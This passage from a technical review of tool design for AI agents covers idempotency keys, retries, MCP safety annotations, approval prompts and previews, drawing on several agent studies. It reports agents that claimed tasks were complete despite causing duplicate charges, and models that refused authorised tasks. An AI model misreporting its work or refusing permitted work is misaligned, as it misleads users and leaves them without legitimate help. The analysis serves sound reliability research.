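Newer models can also be too cautious. In Yang, Mi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 was too cautious with authorised tasks that looked risky. If strong models respond more to the text they are given, accurate descriptions help more, and vague warnings and false reassurances do more harm.

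### A test that would settle it

An experiment could settle this question by adding one true sentence to the description of `delete_customer`, holding everything else fixed, and counting both harmful deletions and needless refusals. The agent would also need a tool for looking up subscriptions. Without one, it could reasonably respond to the new sentence by asking about every deletion, and it would be unfair to count those questions as needless refusals.

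SpellSmith's wrong warning shows why the test needs a third version of the description, with a general warning that contains no fact. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Description | Harmful deletions in 200 tasks with a subscription | Needless refusals or questions in 200 tasks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 6 |
| With "Use this tool with extreme care" | 30 | 70 |
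| With "This immediately cancels any active subscription" | 12 | 10 |

Both additions reduce harm in this example, but the general warning does so partly by discouraging deletions across the board, including harmless ones. The stated fact helps the agent tell harmful deletions from harmless ones. If the last two rows showed similar results, the fact would probably be working mainly as a warning, and its tone would matter more than the exact information.

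The test also needs enough harmful calls at the start to measure a reduction, which Mahapatra's lacked. With about 200 separate tasks per version, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harmful calls from 20% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a drop from 4% to 2% would take about 1,140 tasks per version. Running the same few tasks many times doesn't solve this, because the results would mostly show how the agent handles those particular tasks.

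Finally, the researcher could show each description to the same model in a fresh session and ask what else the deletion would change. If the model correctly answers that the deletion would cancel the subscription, but still deletes without checking in the main test, it has understood the description and more explanation is unlikely to help.

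## What can an agent do when it cannot tell whether a call took effect?

An agent in this position can check the service's records, wait, ask a person, or send the call again. Checking often settles the question, but not if the first request is still on its way. Sending the call again is reliably safe only if the service can recognise the repeat.

Suppose a billing assistant charges Dana Reyes $50 for a renewal, and the payment tool returns a timeout. The network may have lost the request. The service may have charged her card and only the reply went missing. Or the request may still be sitting in a queue, to go through a minute later. The agent looks for the charge and finds nothing, but that fits all three cases if the list of charges takes a while to update. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score an agent's next step by what it would lead to in each case:

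| Next step | Request lost | Request still in progress | Card charged, list out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the same idempotency key | 1 charge | 1 charge | 1 charge |
| Send again with no key or a new one | 1 charge | 2 charges | 2 charges |
| Leave the matter open | No charge | 1 charge | 1 charge |

They count a retry as justified only if a key protects it, or if the evidence rules out both an existing charge and a later one. If an agent resends without a key and the original request happens to have been lost, it charges Dana correctly, but it had no good reason to expect that.

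### Operational ambiguity

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls this problem operational ambiguity: two different histories look the same to the agent, but no next action is safe after both. In symbols, let h and h′ be the two histories, Γ(h) what the tool's interface lets the agent see of h, and A(h) the set of safe next actions after h. The interface is ambiguous if

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅,

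where the second part means that the two sets have no action in common.

If the call to charge Dana's card times out, the service may have charged the card, or the request may have been lost. The agent sees a timeout either way, but it should move on in the first case and send the charge again in the second. A stronger model may be better at guessing which case is likelier, but it can't guarantee the right choice in both because the evidence is the same.

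Looking up the charge or asking a person is usually safe after either history, so the definition would rarely apply if taken literally. It makes more sense if A(h) includes only actions that finish the task.

An interface can solve this problem in two ways. It can reveal the state, so that Γ(h) and Γ(h′) differ, for example with a tool that reports whether a particular request has finished. Or, as with idempotency keys, it can make one action safe after both histories, so that A(h) and A(h′) overlap even though the agent never learns which history it is in.

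### Why checking first can fail

An agent can look for the charge and resend the request only if the charge is missing. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no policy of this kind can guarantee exactly one effect if the original request may still be in flight for an unknown length of time.

The proof compares two worlds. In both, the agent sends a request that would take effect twice if sent twice, the service doesn't accept keys, and the request times out. The original request never takes effect in the "lost" world, but takes effect after a delay δ in the "late" world.

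1. Suppose the agent always completes the task within some time T in the lost world. It can only do that by sending the request again before T is up.
2. If δ is longer than T, every check the agent makes before resending gives the same result in the late world, because there is nothing to find yet.
3. The agent therefore resends in the late world too.
4. The original then goes through, and the effect happens twice.

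So an agent that always resends within five minutes will charge Dana twice if the original takes six. (Li's statement requires δ to exceed T plus the time by which lookups lag behind, but the argument doesn't need the extra margin. A slow lookup only makes the problem worse.)

The agent could avoid duplicates by never resending, but if the original request was lost, the renewal would never happen. A known time limit would also solve the problem. If the service guaranteed that no request takes effect more than two minutes after it was sent, the agent could wait two minutes plus the lookup lag, then check whether the renewal had happened. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

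### How idempotency keys work

With an idempotency key, the service has the job of spotting repeats. Here is an invented call:

```json
{
  "name": "create_charge",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_id": "c_42",
    "amount": 5000,
    "idempotency_key": "renewal-c_42-2026-12"
  }
}
```

The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of charging the card again.

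Li's second proposition is that keys are enough, provided the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent resends with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. Every copy of the request, including any still in transit, has the same key, so at most one copy takes effect, and the acknowledgement means at least one did.

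Real services don't quite meet these conditions. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the company's API saves the first response once execution begins, even if that response is a server error. Every retry with the same key then returns the same error, so the caller never receives an acknowledgement. The key still prevents a duplicate charge, but it doesn't guarantee that the charge goes through at all. Version 2 tries to complete the failed work when the caller retries.

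Keys also expire. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells callers to stop retrying 24 hours after the original request, because version 1 of the API may then discard the key and treat a repeat as a new request. For version 2 the window is 30 days. A caller that still doesn't know the outcome when the window closes shouldn't resend the request with the old key or a new one. It should look up the charge and, if that doesn't settle the matter, contact support. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes, so an agent that applied Stripe's 24-hour rule there and retried after an hour could create a duplicate.

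The agent also has to use the same key each time it retries an operation. If Stripe is still processing the original request, a retry can produce a conflict error, and the agent should wait and try again with the same key. If it treats the conflict as a reason to use a new key, it can start a second charge.

### What agents did in LIMBO

To see how agents behave in practice, Li built LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services covering billing, email, support tickets, social media, databases and software deployment. It injects twelve types of fault and records every effect in a ledger, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The experiments covered 25,930 episodes with nine models, run in a minimal agent program and three production ones.

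The table shows how often agents duplicated an effect under four of the faults. The frontier group has six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the weaker group has two.

| What happened | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change went through and the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The change went through and the service reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
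| The request was still in flight | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, frontier models nearly always checked whether the call had taken effect, which is why they did well when the reply was lost. They did worse when the request was still in flight, because the check found nothing and they sent the request again. Rates for this fault ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Agents that never sent a request again were almost always fine.

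All 123 episodes in which an agent waited at least a minute before resending ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these involved lookups that take time to show recent changes. For example, LIMBO's Sent folder can take two minutes to show a new email, and the delayed requests in this experiment took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them. Suppose the timeout arrives after 30 seconds and the agent then waits two minutes, as the tool description suggests. It checks at 150 seconds, but the email may not appear until 210. The agents had read the description correctly but counted the two minutes from the timeout instead of from when the request took effect.

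The 74% rate for double delivery mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's tools lack protection against repeats, rather than the agents' judgement. It is almost identical for all eight models because the agent sees an ordinary success message and has nothing to react to.

Li then tested four of the models on a version of the services that accepted a key for every write that wasn't already safe to repeat. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. No duplicates occurred in the 432 retries where an agent resent an in-flight request with its original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the end. A host program could prevent agents from changing keys by storing the original key for each operation and ignoring any replacement.

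Of the 1,279 main-experiment episodes in which agents caused a duplicate, they reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% they both reported completion and listed nothing as uncertain. The published rates suggest that in nearly half of those episodes the network had delivered the request twice, so the agent had no reason to doubt its report. The other cases are more worrying, because the agent had usually seen a timeout or an error and could have mentioned it.

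These rates come from tasks that ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates from faults that a lookup can resolve rose from 4% to 7% for frontier models and from 29% to 51% for weaker ones. People seldom add such an instruction when they ask for an invoice, so the rate in everyday use may be higher than 0.5%.

### Building the check into the software

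A developer can also put the check in the program around the model. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, test a wrapper that verifies before it retries:

1. The wrapper sends the call with an idempotency key.
2. If the response leaves the outcome unclear, it waits and checks whether the intended result exists.
3. If the result exists, it reports success. If not, it resends with the same key.
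4. If the check is inconclusive, it tries again until it reaches its retry limit, then reports failure.

The check has to cover the whole result. A wrapper that only looks for an invoice row would report success even if the amount in the row were missing or wrong.

At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another. But the comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The tests used a single small Gemini model, with 25 runs per condition. In a separate test, a version of the wrapper that checked but never resent calls had duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper, and finished slightly more tasks.

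Reporting failure after an inconclusive check is risky because the model may treat the failure as definite and call the tool again. The wrapper's key includes a time period, so a call made in the next period would have a different key, and the service wouldn't recognise it as a repeat.

Li tested a similar guard and found that it helped the weakest model a good deal and the frontier models very little, because they already checked. It made GPT-6 Sol perform worse. After being told that the guard would verify before any identical retry, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help less often (3% of in-flight episodes, down from 12%). But the guard couldn't detect requests in flight either, and duplicates in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%. Automatic retries, which many programming libraries offer, did even more harm. They cut the share of episodes with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%,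 because the software had repeated the request before the model received any error.

Sah and colleagues tested client software that attached a key to every change, but only three of the 12 test tasks used a service that tracked keys. The other services ignored them. Agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered from a lost reply in 33.2% of the runs that they could complete without a fault. When all the services honoured keys, they recovered in 97.2%.

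Even a working key protects only one call. In four of the tasks, Sah and colleagues interrupted a multi-step change, such as a deployment or a database migration. Resending the call never fixed the interrupted change, with or without a key. Checking first worked in 26% of runs, all of them in a cloud deployment where the agent could see that the new service already existed and go on to the next step. In a task using git, the interruption left a lock file, and every later attempt failed because nothing removed the file.

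### Changing the interface in AFT-Bench

Wang's AFT-Bench varies the interface while keeping the task, service, starting state, fault and model the same. The main results come from three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) on six workloads.

| Outcome | Reduction with the stronger interface | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate effects after a lost reply | 56.9 points | 37.5 to 76.4 |
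| Unsafe commits | 50.0 points | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| Wrong final reports | 27.8 points | 18.1 to 37.5 |

An unsafe commit is a change the agent makes even though the record has changed, or the agent's permission has ended, since it planned the call.

The stronger interfaces described the tools better and also gave each operation an identifier, so that a retry didn't repeat it, and they could refuse a change based on an out-of-date record. The results are therefore no evidence that a paragraph about idempotency in a tool description would prevent a double charge at a service that doesn't support idempotent calls.

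The comparison for duplicates is also close to circular. A service that discards repeats can't produce many duplicates, so the 56.9 points mostly measure how often agents cause them without that protection. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited less from the protection than the other two models did, and it gained nothing from verification of its final reports because it was already cautious about claiming success.

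Wang repeated the safety tests with a persistent SQLite database behind the tools. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe commits, and the stronger ones produced none.

### What a description can supply

A description can tell an agent about a safe way to recover, but it can't create one.

| What the agent needs | What a description can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
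| A safe way to resend | State that the tool accepts a key and how long the key lasts | Make the service honour a key |
| A reliable check | State how long new records take to appear | Make a lookup show a request in flight |
| A safe time to wait | State the longest time a request can take to go through | Impose a limit that the service doesn't enforce |
| A clear reply | State whether "success" means finished or merely received | Recover a reply that got lost |

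One part of LIMBO tests the effect of such statements. Li removed every sentence about lag and consistency from the tool descriptions, and duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in 216 matched episodes. This is unusually direct evidence that operational facts in a description prevent harm, because the tools themselves behaved identically and the ledger recorded actual duplicates. The size of the effect is less certain, since the episodes came from only twelve task templates and Li removed several facts at once.

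Marking each write as not idempotent didn't help (24%, compared with 22%). The agents probably already knew that sending an email twice sends two emails, but without the lag notes they couldn't have guessed that an empty search result might be wrong.

The way a key is described can also affect whether a model uses it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT models the full rules and the valid key after a timeout, then added one line showing a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the second key was called a "candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was called an "alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test is artificial, with four tasks and the models' reasoning switched off, but a stray key from an earlier call could plausibly turn up in an agent's context.

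Even if a description supplied all the facts in the table, the agent would still have to combine them. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that tracks every state consistent with the evidence. A separate safety check blocks any action that would newly break a rule in even one of those states. With the safety check always on, two locally run models reached a provably safe completion in 30 of 58 cases when they had the planner's advice, compared with 9 when they had the evidence alone. But the planner receives a full list of possible delays and outcomes in advance, far more than any tool description is likely to contain.

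Zhu and colleagues also let a task end with its outcome marked as unknown or with a handover to a person. For Dana's payment, the agent could report that it requested a $50 charge, received a timeout and couldn't confirm the result. It could also warn against sending the charge again before checking whether the first one went through. The task would remain unfinished, but the person taking over would know what to look for.

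### What simulated faults leave out

All of these experiments inject faults into simulated or test services, so they show what agents do after a fault but not how often faults occur. If one write in 10,000 were still in progress when the agent gave up on it (an invented figure), a duplicate rate of 56% would mean about six duplicates per 100,000 writes. That might be tolerable for social media posts but not for wire transfers.

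The results also depend on the delays the researchers chose. When every late request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of LIMBO episodes. When Li drew the delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84%, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. Keys combined with the guard reached 94% in a minute and a half. Waiting would work much better with a real service whose requests never take longer than a few seconds.

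LIMBO probably makes asking for help more effective than it would be in practice. Its simulated operator can see what happened to any write that returned an error, and answers truthfully after 15 minutes. A real engineer on call might open the same out-of-date list that the agent had just read. The operator's accurate answers partly explain why agents caused fewer duplicates on a platform with no way to look up posts (13%) than with tools that had a lookup (28–31%), since frontier agents usually asked the operator when they had no lookup.

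## Should operational facts be written as text, declared as labels or built into the tool?

A developer who knows that a deletion is permanent can say so in the tool description, set a label that the host's software reads, or change the tool so that the deletion waits or needs someone's approval. Text takes the least effort and can state almost any fact, but it works only if the model acts on it. Built-in safeguards take the most effort, but they can still work when the model fails to act on the fact or never receives it.

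| Where the fact goes | Example for `delete_customer` | Who must act on it | What happens if they don't | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "Deletion is permanent." | The model | The deletion runs | Space in the context |
| Label | `destructiveHint: true` | The host | The deletion runs | Prompts that interrupt the user |
| Delayed deletion | The record stays recoverable for 48 hours | Anyone who notices the mistake in time | The deletion becomes final | Storage, and records that linger after a "successful" deletion |
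| Approval | The server refuses until a person agrees | A person who reads the question | Nothing runs without an answer, but a careless yes lets the deletion through | Waiting, and work that can't run unattended |

### The four MCP labels

MCP annotations are optional yes-or-no fields. A March blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) lists each field's default and describes how a host might use the field.

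| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use by a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

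The default label values are the most cautious ones, so a host that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. Setting `destructiveHint: true` on `delete_customer` therefore adds no information. Only a label that marks a tool as safer than the default, such as `readOnlyHint: true`, gives the host a reason to act differently, and wrongly marking a tool as safe is also the most dangerous kind of mistake.

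A server can call itself read-only and still delete files, so the protocol tells hosts to treat annotations as untrusted hints unless they trust the server. While the proposal was under review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers.

Labels make the most sense inside one organisation. A company that runs its own servers can trust their labels, so it can write one rule, such as "no destructive call without approval", and apply it to hundreds of tools from different teams. Software applies the rule the same way every time, and the rule takes up no space in the model's context.

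Few hosts took advantage of this in March 2026. According to Model Context Protocol, no client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest equivalent in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. A working group is now considering further labels, and Model Context Protocol's charter for the group includes labels that a server sets at run time. Unlike a fixed label on `delete_customer`, these could in principle indicate that a particular customer has an active subscription.

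### What the labels cannot express

Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways the overall result can be wrong even when every call works as designed. They use "compensation" to mean an action that tries to undo an earlier one.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One operation takes effect twice | An identifier for the operation |
| Missing committed effect | The agent finishes a job although a required step never happened | A way to look up the outcome |
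| Orphaned compensation | The agent undoes a step without knowing whether it happened | An undo that checks first |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons a job and something it did remains | A hold, or a reliable undo |
| Premature externalization | A job offer goes out before the approval, which then fails | A way to stage the offer |
| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a meeting room that another branch of the work has given up | A record of what depends on what |
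| Conflicting externalization | Two agents publish incompatible changes to the same file | Something that puts the changes in order |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when |

In their example of residue, an agent with a €1,500 trip budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is €1,600. The agent cancels the trip and gets the hotel money back, but the flight is non-refundable.

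Both booking tools could accurately have the same four labels: they change something, they add rather than destroy, a second call makes a second booking, and they deal with outside companies. These labels don't show the difference that costs the traveller €900. A read-only price quote would have revealed the problem before either booking, and a hold that expires would have let the agent back out. A sentence saying that the ticket is non-refundable would also have given the agent a reason to check the total first.

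If an agent tries to pay an invoice, gets no reply and has to abandon the order, it may request a refund in case the payment went through. If the payment never happened, the refund is a mistake called orphaned compensation. The refund tool could prevent this by checking for the original payment and refunding only what it finds, but no MCP annotation indicates whether a tool does that. `idempotentHint` indicates only that repeating a call is safe, not that the tool accepts an idempotency key, so that fact has to go in the schema or the description.

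Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the annotations can't fully express any of the capabilities needed to rule out the eight anomalies. This standard is demanding because it requires a guarantee that holds in any workflow. A "non-refundable" label wouldn't meet it but could still have saved the price of the flight.

Labels can't prevent some of the anomalies. If an agent has to make two irreversible changes through two unrelated services, it can't guarantee that both happen or neither does unless the services cooperate. The catalogue also leaves out planning mistakes, such as deleting the wrong Dana Reyes.

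### Who asks before a destructive call?

The host can let the user stop a call before forwarding it, or the server can do so after receiving it by sending a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server answers the call with a request for more input, and the host passes the question to the user, then sends the call again with the answer.

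Yao and colleagues read source code to see how often either happens by default. They counted a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. AI models did most of the classification. Two people checked 60 tools and agreed with the models on the confirmation type for 58.

An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82–95%), based on a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry. Another 9% have a check that the model can satisfy itself, for example by setting a `confirm` argument to true. Fewer than 1% request confirmation from a person. Of 168 tools that request it through elicitation by default, 130 can still run when the host can't pass the request on.

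Most hosts don't make up for missing information with an approval step. Of 41 popular open-source hosts, 32 have no such step by default, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 of the toolkits for building agents. Of the other nine, seven ask for approval before ordinary calls, Codex CLI uses the annotations to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code uses a language model to decide.

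Server developers and client developers each have a reason to leave the confirmation of destructive calls to the other. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off its confirmation by default because they expected clients to handle it. Most of the toolkits offer an approval option or a place to add one, and leave the decision to use it to whoever builds the application.

The 60.7% figure for unapproved pairings comes from combining the sampled tools with the 25 applications. It depends heavily on which applications the researchers chose, because servers rarely request approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%. The figure also weights every pairing equally, regardless of how many people use it.

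The researchers then calculated what different defaults would do in the 25 applications.

| Default | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses a destructive call | User gets asked about a non-destructive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label says the tool is read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
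| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation changes little because so few servers use it. Prompting for every tool that isn't labeled as safe has a much larger effect, and mostly means hosts following MCP's own defaults. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labeled as safe. That share could grow if hosts adopted the rule, since a developer whose users complain about prompts could stop the prompts by changing a label.

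The 82.6% figure covers only tools that the researchers' software wrongly flagged as destructive, so it isn't a rate for everyday calls. But a strict host would also prompt for every unlabelled search, and about half of hosted tools outside one large publisher have no labels. Server developers can reduce these prompts by marking searches as read-only.

More approval prompts also don't guarantee more scrutiny. Yao and colleagues counted whether a person has to answer a prompt, not whether the person reads it. Someone who has approved 40 harmless calls may approve the 41st out of habit.

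The option in the last row of the table would make many tools unusable, although it looks safest. Most hosts can't relay the server's question, so the server would refuse the call. It would sometimes refuse a call that the user had just approved in the host's own prompt, because MCP has no way to pass that approval to the server. The researchers suggest adding a way to do this.

### Fields instead of sentences

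Gaikwad (2026) argues in *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* that services should give agents machine-readable signals wherever possible. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal, not a standard. The current version, dated 30 June 2026, is informational and expires on 1 January 2027.

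Gaikwad's main argument in the draft is that models follow sentences such as "call this carefully" inconsistently, so a service should instead return a field saying whether a failed call is worth retrying, accept idempotency keys, and mark high-risk operations as needing confirmation. Gaikwad still recommends stating every side effect in prose in the description, and the draft's example description includes a warning that changing a user's email address sends a verification message.

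The draft gives no measurements to support the claim about uneven compliance. A field such as `"reversible": false` has no special force if it only goes into the model's context, because the model still has to decide how to respond to it. The field is much more reliable when the host's software reads it and stops the call. The notes in search results in Zhao and colleagues' reservation tests suggest that when a fact arrives may matter as much as its format.

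### Previews, approvals and delays

A preview, or dry run, delivers the fact at a good moment. The agent asks what a call would do, and the service answers without doing it. In Gaikwad's example, archiving a project would close 14 tasks and notify six people. An invented preview for `delete_customer` could look like this:

```json
{
  "dry_run": true,
  "would_change": {
    "customers_deleted": 1,
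    "subscriptions_cancelled": 1
  },
  "reversible": false
}
```

A description can only state the general rule that deleting a customer cancels any active subscription. The preview shows that this customer has one, so the agent doesn't need to remember the rule or look up the subscription. The preview can also show the user the same information. But it reports only the effects its developer programmed it to find, and an agent can read it and proceed anyway unless the tool also requires a person's approval.

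*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial system for managing work across chains of stores that builds these safeguards into many of its 85 tools. Tools that change data require idempotency keys, and the riskier ones offer previews. When a call needs approval, the system saves the call's exact details so the call a person approves is the one that runs. The agent can do other work while it waits for approval.

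Twenty of the tools need approval, and the system can also raise or lower a call's risk level at run time. An action that can't be undone goes up a level, as does one that affects more than ten records, while an action on a single record goes down a level. High-risk calls need approval. Software applies rules like these consistently, but a badly designed rule can give the wrong result every time. For example, if a medium-risk tool permanently deleted one customer, the two adjustments would cancel out and the call would run without approval, unless the developer had made approval compulsory for that tool.

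The same model completed 88% of 50 tasks with this system and 64% with conventional tools, but it used 37% more tokens and took 48% longer with the system. Most of the gain probably came from another feature, which lets the agent write "downtown branch" instead of an exact ID. Errors from invented IDs fell from 14 to two. Pan and Hou didn't count harmful calls, so the test gives an idea of how much time and how many tokens built-in safeguards add, but not how much damage they prevent. The token figure is also a little unclear, because the comparison shows an extra 680 tokens per task, while another part of the paper reports a net saving of 680.

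A delay can work even if nobody recognises the danger before the call, as long as someone notices the damage in time. PocketOS's customers noticed it the next morning, and Railway's API now allows 48 hours. An email can likewise be held for ten minutes before it goes out, but a delay is no help once the email has arrived. A delay is also a nuisance when someone wants data gone immediately, for instance because it contains a leaked password.

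### Learning contracts from documentation and past runs

A formal contract lists what must be true before a tool call and what becomes true afterwards, in terms that software can check. Writing contracts by hand for every tool is slow, so *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to infer them. Each contract includes preconditions, effects, a risk level and, optionally, a cost.

1. The model receives evidence about a tool, such as its name, description, schema and documentation. It may also see traces, which record the state before and after past calls.
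2. It writes a contract as structured data.
3. A program translates the terms into a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" and "event ID" become the same thing, and rejects invalid entries.
4. At each step of a task, a filter uses the contracts to show the agent only the tool that it needs next.

The researchers tested this on 100 synthetic tools for which they already had correct contracts. With documentation, the models identified preconditions almost perfectly (an average F1 score of 1.00, where 1 means no errors or omissions). They were less accurate on effects, scoring 0.77. They got the risk level right only 63% to 67% of the time, and documentation barely helped. This is the weakest result for preventing harm, because a host would use the risk level to decide whether to ask first. The best complete contracts, which drew on both documentation and traces, matched the correct ones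 exactly for 77% of the tools.

A small error in a contract can block a whole task. Several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the ID of one event, so the filter did not treat that tool as ready. With contracts based on documentation alone, the filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps, no tool in 7.8% and a wrong one in the rest.

Traces raised this to 100%, but they mostly came from correct runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so they already contained the connections that the filter needed. Agents completed 98% of tasks with the best learned contracts, 99% with the correct contracts and 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools at once.

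The effects in these contracts mostly connect one step to the next. A contract for `delete_customer` could require that the customer have no active subscription, and software could then withhold the tool until that was true. But the model could write this condition only if the fixed vocabulary had a term for subscriptions and the evidence mentioned them. The tests simulated all the tool calls. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts for actions such as deleting or sending.

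### Blocking actions that cannot be undone

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead have a person write the facts. A curator records how to undo the changes each tool makes. Before a call runs, a program searches these records for a way to undo it and scores each step. In the table, w is the curator's confidence in the record, from 0 to 1.

| How the action can be undone | Example | Score |
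|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | None in the airline tests | w |
| It is reversible while some condition holds | Changing the baggage on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action partly makes up for it | Changing flights and paying a price difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| It reaches someone outside | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

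The program takes the lowest score among the steps and blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. As an illustration, if w is 0.95, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.855 and the call runs, but a loss of 0.2 gives 0.76 and the call is blocked. A language model can draft records for a new tool from its documentation, but they have no effect until the curator accepts them. The researchers didn't test how accurate such drafts are.

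In tests of the gate itself on τ²-bench, with six models in three domains, average task scores rose in eight of the 18 model-domain combinations, mainly for weaker models handling airline bookings. Scores often fell in retail and for stronger models. One model's retail score dropped from 0.455 to 0.213.

The retail results show a flaw in using reversibility as the test. The program blocked that model 150 times when it tried to return delivered items, because a return has effects outside the system. But customers are entitled to return items, and a return that can't be undone may be what the customer wants.

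It is also unclear whether the carefully written records helped. In one experiment, the program accepted only exact reversals. The airline records contained none, so it blocked nearly every change. Blocking them raised the airline score by 0.087, about as much as the full system, which checks each action and raised it by 0.080. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a task score doesn't measure prevented harm.

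### Matching the fact to the remedy

The case for better text is mostly practical. A sentence works with existing tools and hosts, and it can state conditions that no current label covers, such as "refundable for 24 hours, except promotional fares".

Text, labels and confirmation steps in an MCP server have no effect on an agent that works from the command line, as the PocketOS agent did. A deletion delay in Railway's own API would have protected the data whichever route the agent took. Idempotency keys also work at the service itself, which is why they helped so much in LIMBO.

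Stronger models may need less help of every kind. If a model could reliably tell a harmless call from a dangerous one, users would see far fewer approval prompts. Qwen Code's classifier is an early version of this, although Yao and colleagues didn't measure how good its decisions are. But even a very capable model can't supply a fact that exists only in a private company's code.

For `delete_customer`, it therefore makes sense to start with the sentence about subscriptions, because it takes a minute to write. The destructive label takes almost no effort to add and helps with the few hosts that use it. If a wrong deletion would do serious damage, the developer should also add a preview or a delay. Text, labels and previews all depend on the developer knowing what the deletion affects, but a delay can also protect against consequences that nobody thought to write down, as long as restoring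 the customer also restores everything else the deletion changed.
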